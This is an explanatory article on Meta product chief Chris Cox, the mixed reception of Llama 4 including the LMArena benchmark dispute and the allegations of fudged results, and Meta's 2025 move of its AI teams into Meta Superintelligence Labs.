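# Chris Cox, the reception of Llama 4 and Meta's 2025 reorganization of its AI work

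## Cox's charge of generative AI and what he promised for Llama 4

Chris Cox is the chief product officer of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In early 2025 he also oversaw its generative AI unit, which built Llama, Meta's family of large language models. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a mixed reception. On June 30 Meta moved its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. In December CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that Cox no longer oversaw the generative AI unit.

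Cox graduated from Stanford in 2004 with a degree in symbolic systems and joined Facebook the next year as its thirteenth software engineer, according to Meta's biography of him, *Chris Cox*. He helped build the first version of News Feed, became vice president of product in 2008 and rose to chief product officer in 2014. He left in March 2019, after chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a shift towards encrypted messaging, and returned to the same job in June 2020.

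Cox's job is wider than his title suggests. At an investor conference in March 2025, his interviewer from the bank Morgan Stanley said he ran Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, Threads, the generative AI work, AI research and much of the company's privacy work. This list comes from *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference* (2025), a machine-generated transcript with a fair number of garbled words, but Meta's biography of Cox gives the same one.

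### The GenAI unit and FAIR

The generative AI unit, GenAI, reported to Cox from the day Meta created it. Zuckerberg announced the product group on Monday, February 27, 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three days after Meta released the first Llama model. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) named Cox as the executive above it and Ahmad Al-Dahle as its leader. Al-Dahle had joined Meta in 2020 after 16 years at Apple. The group's task was to bring the language and image models Meta's researchers were already making into the company's apps faster.

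Al-Dahle ran the unit day to day. Later in 2023 he had 551 people under him, according to internal data obtained by Varnham O'Regan and Huang (*The Key People Driving Meta's Generative AI Work*). He was still one of its heads on May 27, 2025, when Cox sent staff a memo that split the unit in two and made Al-Dahle co-leader of the half responsible for Llama (Axios, *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, 2025). The memo is good evidence that Cox still had authority over the unit seven weeks after Llama 4 came out. In March, Cox had described GenAI as "now the thing I'm spending almost all of my time on".

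FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, is a separate and older organization. Cox told the Morgan Stanley audience that it had just turned ten and that Meta had set it up to do next-generation research in the open. Its best-known product is PyTorch, a software library that developers across the industry use to build and train AI models. The 2023 plan left long-term research outside the new product group, although some of Al-Dahle's staff came from FAIR.

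### What "open-weight" means

Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI and Google did with their leading models. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights, so that others can run the model on their own machines and train it further.

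Meta usually calls Llama "open source", a stronger claim than "open weights". Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, the usual standard for the term, as Fortune (2024) noted. Meta gives the models away under its own licence, and some developers find the terms commercially restrictive, according to Business Ghana's *Mark Zuckerberg says that Meta's Llama models have hit 1B downloads*. Winkler, in *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon*, pointed out that the licence also prohibited using multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) in the EU, and every Llama 4 model is multimodal. Cox has used both terms, once in the phrase "open source or open weights".

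### The forecasts of March 5, 2025

At the Morgan Stanley conference, an event for investors, the interviewer opened with the standard warning that forward-looking statements might turn out wrong and that Meta had no duty to update them. Cox gave no release date for Llama 4 but said Meta had finished the smaller model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data. Asked what excited him most about the new generation, he named three things.

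Cox first said that Meta was trying to pack the intelligence of the large Llama 3 models into really small ones, which could answer quickly and cheaply "on devices on a single host". He then described reasoning and "agentic" uses, by which he meant operating a web browser and other tools, as the basis of what people now expected from a new model.

Last, Llama 4 would be an "omni model" that handled images and voice natively. Cox explained that voice assistants usually need one program to turn the user's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read it aloud, while a model with native speech takes in and produces sound itself. He thought this was "a huge deal for the interface". As an example, he described his ten-year-old son talking to the existing Meta AI assistant on a drive to school about his level-four druid in Dungeons & Dragons. Cox said native voice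 would open up more conversations of that kind.

NBC Washington's *Meta product chief says Llama 4 will power AI agents*, a CNBC story, reported without qualification that Llama 4 "will have reasoning capabilities" and would create agents able to use a browser. Cox was a little less definite in the transcript, where he introduced the small models with "We're trying to" and mentioned reasoning as something the market expected. But he was answering a direct question about Llama 4, so a listener would have had good reason to expect all three.

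Cox was more guarded elsewhere in the interview. Meta planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, much of it on AI infrastructure, and Cox's case for the spending went beyond Llama. He said the science of training was changing quickly. Leading models had moved to a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on any given word, and developers were still figuring out how to use it well. If language models turned out to need less computing power than Meta had bought, the teams that rank ads and short videos had plenty of uses for the chips.

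In his last answer, Cox urged patience. As a member of Stanford's AI laboratory, he had seen its self-driving car win a desert race in 2005, after which everyone thought self-driving cars were three to five years away. He expected the subtle and "deeply human" parts of intelligence to take much longer than skill at mathematics.

### A billion downloads, the launch and LlamaCon

On March 18 Cox posted that Llama had passed a billion downloads. Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025) gave the same figure and named Spotify among the users. The total was 650 million in early December, according to Business Ghana. On March 5 Cox had cited more than 800 million downloads, or "a million a day", which is about the average over the two years since the first release. Going from 800 million to a billion in 13 days would take about 15 million downloads a day, so the 800 million figure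 was probably out of date when he gave it.

Downloads are also a weak measure of use, because one company may download the same file many times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people with it. The billion downloads were all of earlier models, so they were not evidence of Llama 4's quality.

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on a Saturday in early April, and Cox called them best in class in his launch post. Criticism began within days. On April 29, Cox opened the keynote at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for developers who use Llama.

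Cox began by recalling that two years earlier, colleagues had told the people behind Llama "You guys are nuts," according to The Next Platform's *With Its Llama API Service, Meta Platforms Finally Becomes A Cloud* (2025). They asked why Meta would spend so much on a model and then give it away, and whether outside developers would distract the company from its own products. Cox then said that downloads had reached 1.2 billion and that Scout could take in so much text at once that a user could give it the entire US tax code and ask for help with a return. According to Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025), he showed a picture of a heavily muscled llama to represent Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta had not released, and hinted at further "dot" versions of Llama 4 without saying when they would come.

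Cox does not seem to have answered the criticism of Llama 4 in his keynote. Engadget's minute-by-minute coverage records no reply, and The Next Platform's long quotations contain none. Winkler, who thought the release controversial and the conference a missed chance, doesn't mention one either. All three could have missed a passing remark, but probably not a considered response. The audience could not press him because the event took no questions from the floor. He chose to discuss older doubts about open release, on which he could say that events had favoured Meta.

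His one concession was about a different product, Meta AI. He said many people do not know what to do with it or what it can do. In March he had called it the most used AI assistant, with 700 million monthly users. Both can be true because Meta had built the assistant into apps that billions of people already open every day, which also makes the user count poor evidence of how good the underlying model was.

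### Which forecasts came true by the end of April

"Best in class" is promotion unless the speaker names the models being compared and the tests used to compare them. The same is true of Cox's claim at LlamaCon that open models can be "performant at the frontier". His March forecasts are more useful because anyone could compare them with what Meta had shipped by the time he spoke there.

Engadget noted that Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. In the session after Cox's keynote, Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the data company Databricks, nudged Zuckerberg for one. Ghodsi also asked for closer integration of agents, which Winkler thought Meta could not offer at the time. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had presented its Qwen3 models the evening before, and Winkler thought they met both needs much better.

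Cox's "single host" claim was accurate, since Scout fits on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and Maverick fits on one server board with eight of them. But neither model was small enough for phones or laptops, and a smaller one existed only as an internal project called "Little Llama", which Zuckerberg mentioned at the conference without giving a date.

Meta delivered only part of the omni model. It trained Llama 4 on images and text together from the start, which Winkler counted as a real difference from Qwen3. The released models don't support speech. They take text and images as input and produce only text, although The Next Platform lists sound among Maverick's inputs.

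Eight weeks was too short a time to fairly call these forecasts false, since Cox had given no dates for them and was still promising further versions of Llama 4. But he had called reasoning and tool use the minimum for a new model, and the April release did not meet that standard.

### His case for open release

Cox's main argument to investors was that publishing model weights helps Meta hire top researchers. Facebook's engineers had built the company on free software such as Linux and MySQL, he said, and many of the best researchers still want to work that way. Some favor openness for safety, some for geopolitical reasons, and some because outsiders can audit the result. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders adapt the models to niche uses and find improvements that Meta can adopt, including to how the software runs on particular chips.

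This is a coherent business case, but it depends on Llama staying good enough to attract such people. Cox acknowledged this when he said that developers come to love open models "if we do it well".

At LlamaCon, Cox said that two years earlier, in what he called "peak AI Doomer", everybody had said that open models would fall into the hands of bad guys. He argued that open AI can be safer, "just like Linux, because it can be audited and improved in broad daylight".

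The comparison holds only in part. A programmer can read the source code of Linux, find a flaw and correct it for everyone who installs the update. Outsiders can test an open-weight model far more thoroughly than a closed one and can study its internal workings, but nobody can read its billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. Meta also cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it, and whoever holds that copy can train the safeguards out of it. Cox's reply addresses accidental flaws, but the original objection was about people who would deliberately misuse a model that works as intended.

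Meta responded to safety worries with Purple Llama, a set of free safety tools that Cox promoted in a post in December 2023. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and "purple" work combines the two. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) describes the first two tools. CyberSec Eval measures how often a language model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with a cyberattack. In its first tests, Meta found "meaningful cybersecurity risks" of both kinds. Llama Guard is a separate model that checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs so that a developer can block risky material.

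The stated aim was to "level the playing field" by giving small developers protections that would otherwise take a large company's resources to build. This helps developers who want a safe product. But Llama Guard runs alongside the main model and works only if the developer installs it, so a person who downloads Llama to misuse it can leave it out.

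## How developers and evaluators received Llama 4

Outsiders could first test Cox's "best in class" claim on April 5, 2025, when Meta released Scout and Maverick for download. Fortune (2026) described Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud". The first independent scores were better than that description suggests, and much of the damage to Llama 4's reputation came from how Meta had presented one result on a popular leaderboard.

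### Scout, Maverick and the Behemoth preview

Llama 4 uses the mixture-of-experts design that Cox had described to investors in March. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a router picks a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The model runs only those, but the computer still has to hold all the experts in memory.

Scout has 109 billion parameters and 16 experts, and Maverick has 400 billion parameters and 128 experts, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Each uses about 17 billion parameters per token. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is 10 million tokens for Scout and one million for Maverick, up from 128,000 for Llama 3.

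Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active at a time. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta had already used it to train Maverick to imitate its outputs. Meta reported that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but nobody outside the company could check this.

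### What the models did well

Llama 4's clearest advantage was its low price. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, put Maverick's median price at 24 cents per million input tokens and 77 cents per million output tokens, and Scout's at 15 and 40 cents. GPT-4o cost up to ten times as much, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

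The models also performed well, at least on standard tests. On April 7 Maverick scored 49 on Artificial Analysis' index of seven tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one point behind GPT-4o and four behind the leader, DeepSeek's V3. Scout scored 36, level with GPT-4o-mini. Artificial Analysis then began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", and by April 9 Scout had risen to 43 and Maverick to 50. Maverick came close to V3 with fewer than half as many active parameters, which makes it faster and cheaper to run, and it could read images, which V3 could not.

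The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, ranked Maverick 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time of release. By December 2026 Maverick had fallen to 160th of 248, but few models from early 2025 would rank high by then. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Maverick scored 67%, compared with 51% for a Llama 3.1 model from July 2024 (Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*).

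Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, gave Llama 4 a mixed review in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025). He called the evaluation scores solid, liked that image input worked on release day, and expected researchers to get a lot of use out of open models with such long context windows.

### Coding, long texts and the missing reasoning model

Maverick did badly on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. It solved 16% of them in Epoch AI's records, while an OpenAI model released nine days later solved 32%. Maverick also scored 4% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and 0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The puzzle scores are less damning, since the same OpenAI model also scored 4% on ARC-AGI-1.

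The long-context results were worse. Meta's main evidence for the 10-million-token window was a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find one planted fact in a long text. Lambert thought passing this test was necessary but not sufficient for a good long-context model. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, set a harder test in which models read long narratives and had to track changes over time and distinguish what a character knows from what the reader knows. The Decoder reported on April 7 that, with 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than the older Llama 3.3.

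A text of 120,000 tokens fills little more than 1% of Scout's stated window. Meta had trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its design to extend that to 10 million, but here Scout failed well inside the range it had trained on. In Scout's defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a reasoning model, and Lambert suspected that faulty setups at the companies hosting Llama 4 had caused some of the strangest early results. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of the GenAI unit, also blamed the setups and said the public versions would need several days to get "dialed in". Still, there was good reason to doubt Scout's answers when Cox suggested three weeks later that a user could give it the whole US tax code.

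Meta had also raised expectations of a reasoning model. In January, Zuckerberg told investors that "our reasoning models and larger model are looking good too" and that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead", remarks quoted at the time by Willison (2025), a programmer who documents new language models. None of the April models was a reasoning model. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that even Behemoth's preview scores were lower than those of three reasoning models: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the three, DeepSeek-R1 was already available for anyone to download.

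Developers who cared about open models also had complaints about the licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Other developers must display a "Built with Llama" label and start the names of derived models with "Llama". The Decoder reported that Meta excluded EU developers, citing "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, though people in the EU could still use products built on the models. DeepSeek, by contrast, had released its latest flagship under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions.

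The models' size bothered hobbyists and academics more. Alibaba offered Qwen 2.5 in seven sizes, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, while the smallest Llama 4 model had 109 billion. A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory, which these users usually lack. Lambert concluded that Llama was "no longer the open standard".

### The LMArena dispute

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a site where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple percentage of wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a score such that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. For models with scores *a* and *b*, the formula on the site's scale is:

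P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Meta's launch post reported that Maverick scored 1417, putting it second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the post attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which small print elsewhere in Meta's materials described as "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch first reported the difference, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Testers had already noticed that the Maverick they downloaded behaved quite differently from the one on the site.

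LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the match-ups, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, which suggests that presentation explained part of its success. The adjustment would not have fully accounted for a chatty tone that voters might like.

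In a statement reproduced by Willison, LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected companies to, and should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised new rules and added the public version of Maverick to its leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on April 12. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that this was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the exact rank, because many scores were nearly equal and the old Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

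Meta did not apologize, and its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on LMArena. Zuckerberg later acknowledged that Meta had submitted a version optimized for the test, according to *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025), the text of a Wall Street Journal report.

Meta had disclosed the experimental version on launch day, although Fortune wrote that it "later admitted" using special versions. The Verge thought the submission broke no explicit rule. But it was misleading for Meta to cite the score as evidence of Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", because this combined the price of a model that developers could use with the score of one they could not. Willison, who had been impressed by the second-place ranking, told The Verge that the score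 was "completely worthless to me".

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presented evidence that the experimental Maverick was one of many experimental versions. The study covered about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models in the Arena.

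Researchers collected about 5,800 match-ups from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity, to find models that companies were testing in secret. They counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

Private testing matters because every Arena score contains some luck. A company that tests *N* versions and publishes only the best score will, on average, publish a higher score than a company that tests one:

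E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > E[*s*ₖ], for *N* ≥ 2

Each *s* is a measured score, and the inequality holds even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different candidates for another release scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. The difference was noise, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher. LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena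 pointed out that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume. It estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. An 11-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%.

That is far too little to explain the gap between second place and 32nd. Meta's tuning probably mattered much more than luck. LMArena argued that any larger gain has to come from "substantial model improvements", but on its site an improvement is whatever voters prefer, and in the published match-ups they preferred long answers with emoticons.

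LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January. "We helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4," the organizers acknowledged, as quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. They also said they published scores only for publicly released models, but this was not true of the experimental Maverick. Willison was disappointed that their first reply ignored the incentive to enter dozens of versions and keep the best.

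The paper by Singh and colleagues is good evidence that Meta tested many private versions. But they could not see those versions' scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can tell from the paper how much this testing raised the score of 1417.

### The test-set allegation and LeCun's remarks

A more serious accusation circulated in the same week. On 1Point3Acres, a forum popular with Chinese people in North America, an anonymous user who claimed to have worked on Llama 4 wrote that the company's leadership had "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process", and claimed to have resigned over it. A model trained on test questions can score well on them from memory. The quotation is from the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* presented the allegation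 as being that the leaders had mixed in the test sets, not just suggested it.

Al-Dahle publicly denied the charge, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He had an obvious interest in denying it, but the accuser gave no name and offered no documents, and the allegation remains unproven. The accuser also linked the departure of Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, to the affair, but had only heard this from others. Lambert thought her departure was probably unrelated to Llama 4.

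Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder also reported the admission. LeCun was a senior insider, but he had not led the team and was leaving Meta to start his own company.

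LeCun's words support a narrower charge than the one in the anonymous post. Choosing a different version of a model for each test makes a product look better than any single version is, but it does not require training on the answers. Meta is known to have done this for LMArena. LeCun spoke of "benchmarks" in the plural, so he may have meant that Meta did the same on other tests, but he did not name them in the published quotations.

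### The delay of Behemoth

Behemoth might have repaired Llama 4's reputation. Meta had planned internally to release it in April, in time for LlamaCon, and then moved the target to June. In mid-May the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta had delayed it until "fall or later". According to the report, engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release, and others worried it would not live up to Meta's public claims about it. Meta had never announced a release date, and its spokesman declined to comment.

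OpenAI and Anthropic were also late with large models at the time, so some of Meta's difficulty may have been common to the field. But Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 researchers behind the first Llama paper, and a different team had built the later models. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a set of technical notes, that Meta eventually abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly.

The Journal's sources said that senior executives were frustrated with the team that built Llama 4 and blamed it for the lack of progress on Behemoth, and that Meta was considering "significant management changes" to its AI product group. Cox oversaw that team, so he could have been one of the frustrated executives, one of the managers at risk, or both. Less than two weeks later, he sent the memo that split the GenAI unit in two.

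## The reorganization and the reports that Cox lost the generative AI unit

Cox announced his last known reorganization of the GenAI unit in a memo dated May 27, 2025. Less than five weeks later, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI teams under Alexandr Wang. The order of events is well documented, but there is much less evidence about when and why Cox's responsibility for the unit ended.

### Cox's memo of May 27

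Cox split the unit in two by function. Connor Hayes took charge of AI Products, which covered the Meta AI assistant, the chatbot-building tool AI Studio and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel jointly led AGI Foundations, whose name refers to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with human-level ability across many tasks. AGI Foundations covered the Llama models, reasoning and voice. The last two were features Cox had forecast for Llama 4 in March but Meta had not delivered in April. FAIR stayed separate, except for one multimedia team that moved into AGI Foundations.

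Cox told staff he wanted to give each organization "more ownership" and make the teams less dependent on one another. Axios reported that Meta hoped smaller teams would develop products faster. No executives left and Meta cut no jobs, though it moved in some leaders from other parts of the company.

The reorganization was milder than the management changes that the Wall Street Journal's sources had said Meta was considering. Al-Dahle still led Llama, but now with a co-leader.

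### Zuckerberg's approach to Wang

In April 2025, shortly after the release of Llama 4, Zuckerberg began asking people outside Meta for advice. One of them was Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data for training AI models. They spoke for about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. The two men told this story on a podcast in October 2026, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells it.

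Wang first recommended "talent density", meaning a small number of very good people, and then a willingness to start from scratch. On the podcast, Zuckerberg said that Meta was unhappy with "the trajectory that we were on" and that he had been willing to put together a new team. He needed someone who could persuade top researchers to leave their labs.

Both men had reason to tell a flattering story about how their partnership began, and they told it 18 months later. But Fortune had already reported in June 2025 that the two began spending more time together that April, which supports the date they gave.

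In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired Wang, without buying the company outright. Fortune (2025) compared the arrangement to earlier deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired leading people from AI start-ups without acquiring the businesses, a structure that antitrust regulators find harder to block.

### The June 30 memo

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs to staff on June 30, in a memo that Fortune published in full. The new division would include "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new lab to develop the next generation of models. "Foundations" and "product" were the two halves that Cox had created 34 days earlier, and he had left FAIR separate.

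Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, who had run the code-hosting company GitHub, was to "partner with Alex to lead MSL" and take charge of AI products and applied research. The two already knew each other because Friedman was a longtime investor in Scale (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*).

Zuckerberg did not name Cox in the memo. He listed 11 newly hired researchers, most of them from OpenAI and Google. The only serving Meta manager he mentioned was "Connor", evidently Hayes. Friedman was to work with Connor "to define his role going forward", but it is unclear whom "his" refers to.

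Zuckerberg moved every AI team that Cox had overseen, but he did not tell staff in this memo what would happen to Cox's own responsibilities or whom Wang would report to.

Zuckerberg wrote that he was excited about the progress planned for Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and that Meta was committed to building out these models. The new lab would work on their successors "in parallel", aiming to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". On paper, the Llama team still had its job, and Zuckerberg did not present the change as a judgment on the people who had built Llama 4. His friendly tone is weak evidence of what he thought, though, because a chief executive would hardly tell thousands of employees that he had lost faith in them.

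### The August split

That arrangement lasted about seven weeks. In August Meta split MSL into four groups and dissolved AGI Foundations, according to Capital Brief, which cited a memo obtained by Bloomberg. The Information, a technology news site, counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months.

One of the groups was TBD Lab, which develops Meta's newest large models. The Information expected five recent recruits to be among its leaders: Jack Rae, Ruoming Pang, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren and Pei Sun. Four of them were on Zuckerberg's June 30 list of new researchers.

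Wang led this reorganization. Fortune (2025) reported that he now had thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers under him and wanted to rein in the operation. In May, Cox had decided how to organize the people building Llama. Wang had that authority by August, and he abolished one of the two groups Cox had set up.

### CNBC's report of December 9, 2025

On December 9 CNBC reported that Cox no longer oversaw the GenAI unit. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no date for the change.

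Much of the story was about Avocado, the code name of Meta's next large model. eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* reports that, according to CNBC's sources, Meta now aimed to release Avocado in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that a Meta spokesperson, responding to talk of delays, said training was "going according to plan". That statement neither confirms nor denies what the sources said about Cox.

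"No longer oversees" means only that Cox once oversaw the unit and now does not. Saying that he "was removed" adds that somebody made a decision about him in particular, which does not follow. An executive can also lose a unit because the company abolishes it or merges it into something larger, and Meta had done both.

By December, the GenAI unit no longer existed. Cox had divided it in May, Zuckerberg had moved both halves into MSL in June, and Meta had dissolved AGI Foundations in August. Cox's responsibility for it therefore most likely ended on June 30, more than five months before CNBC's story. The date matters because a reader who dates the change to December will look for its cause in the events of that autumn.

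There is good support for the basic fact that Cox lost the GenAI unit. Four weeks before CNBC's story, Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, reported that LeCun had answered to Cox before the June reorganization and to Wang after it. This change concerned AI research rather than the GenAI unit, but both went into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) on the same day. Mann and Huang, in *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, charted more than 60 of the division's leaders and researchers as of January 2026 and found that nearly 30 reported directly to Wang.

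None of this strictly rules out that Wang reported to Cox, as Al-Dahle once had, but the arrangement would be strange because both men are chief officers and Zuckerberg had recruited Wang personally. The Sources article *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a visit in September 2025, when the new lab's researchers were sitting beside Zuckerberg's desk in an area that required a special badge. CNBC's sources addressed the question directly, so their claim adds to the evidence from the memos.

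### Meta's biography of Cox

The main evidence against these reports comes from Meta. On December 1, 2026, almost a year after CNBC's story, Meta's website still listed Cox as the leader of the company's "Generative AI, AI Research, and Privacy organizations", along with its main apps. A company's approved description of its own executive would normally count for more than the word of unnamed sources.

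In this case it probably should not, because the text looks out of date. It lists "AI Research" and "Generative AI", which were the divisions before June 2025. The list also matches the one Cox's interviewer gave at the Morgan Stanley conference in March 2025, so Meta had probably written the biography by then. *Alexandr Wang*, Meta's biography of its chief AI officer, describes him as leading MSL, which contains the successors to both organizations.

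Meta has also been slow to update Cox's biography before. An earlier version, Meta's *Chief Product Officer*, was still online in May 2024 and mentioned no AI unit, although Cox had overseen GenAI for more than a year. Meta could be just as slow to remove the unit from his biography.

The one reason for doubt is that Meta's *Media Gallery* includes Wang, so Meta has certainly revised its list of executives since the reorganization and might have been expected to notice the contradiction. But someone could add a new executive without rereading the other biographies. Meta may also have kept the wording because Cox still runs the apps in which people use its AI features. In that case the biography would be imprecise rather than false, and it would still not mean that he manages the people who build the models.

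### The case that Llama 4 cost Cox the unit

Cox oversaw the team that built Llama 4 and had promoted the model to investors and developers. It disappointed many of those developers, and the leaderboard affair embarrassed the company. Zuckerberg has said he was unhappy with Llama 4's direction and was ready to rebuild the team. CNBC's sources connected the change in Cox's duties with the model's poor reception.

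LeCun gave the most direct account of Zuckerberg's reaction, telling the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this", as reported by The Decoder. LeCun said Zuckerberg had sidelined the whole GenAI organization as a result. Taken literally, "everyone who was involved" includes the executive in charge.

LeCun was well placed to know, since he reported to Cox at the time, but he was not a neutral witness. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) reports that he used those words about Wang in the same interview. He also described large language models, the GenAI unit's main product, as a dead end on the way to superintelligence. His low opinion of the unit's work might have given him a reason to exaggerate Zuckerberg's anger at Wang's predecessors, though his quarrel with Wang gave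 him no obvious reason to do so.

LeCun was also speaking about a group, and he did not single out Cox in the published remarks about Zuckerberg's loss of confidence. He and Zuckerberg also describe somewhat different complaints. LeCun was talking about how the team had presented its benchmark results, which is a matter of trust, while Zuckerberg has spoken of the models' "trajectory", which is a matter of performance. An executive two levels above the people who ran the tests might bear much of the blame for weak models but little for a misleading score.

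### The case that Zuckerberg centralized all AI work

It is also possible that Zuckerberg decided to gather all of Meta's AI work into one division, with leaders from outside the company, without making any particular judgement about Cox. Cox's job would then have shrunk because a large part of it had been AI.

The scope of the reorganization is the best evidence that Zuckerberg wanted to do more than take Llama away from the people responsible for Llama 4. He could have done that by giving the GenAI unit a new head, but he also moved FAIR, which was a separate organization. Cox remained chief product officer.

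Cox would have been an odd choice to run the kind of AI lab Zuckerberg wanted, even if Llama 4 had been a success. In the September 2025 interview with Sources, Zuckerberg said a lab should have as few people as possible, each able to keep the whole project in mind. He also wanted few layers of management, because he thought people's technical skills start to decay once they become managers. Cox, by contrast, was responsible for five apps and much of Meta's privacy work.

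Some of the relationships behind the new division also began before Llama 4's troubles. Zuckerberg wrote in the June memo that he and Wang had worked together for several years, and that Friedman had spent the past year on a group that advises Meta.

A preference for technical depth and small teams does not explain the choice of Wang, however. Goldman noted that Wang is not a computer scientist, and the division he took over had thousands of people and plenty of management. By those criteria alone, he would have been nearly as odd a choice as Cox. By Zuckerberg's account, Wang's strength was recruiting, which mattered because Zuckerberg thought after Llama 4 that the existing team was not good enough.

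### What the dates can settle

Cox's memo came seven weeks after the release of Llama 4, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he lost the unit because of the model. If Zuckerberg had lost confidence in Cox in April, he probably would not have let Cox redesign the organization and choose its leaders at the end of May.

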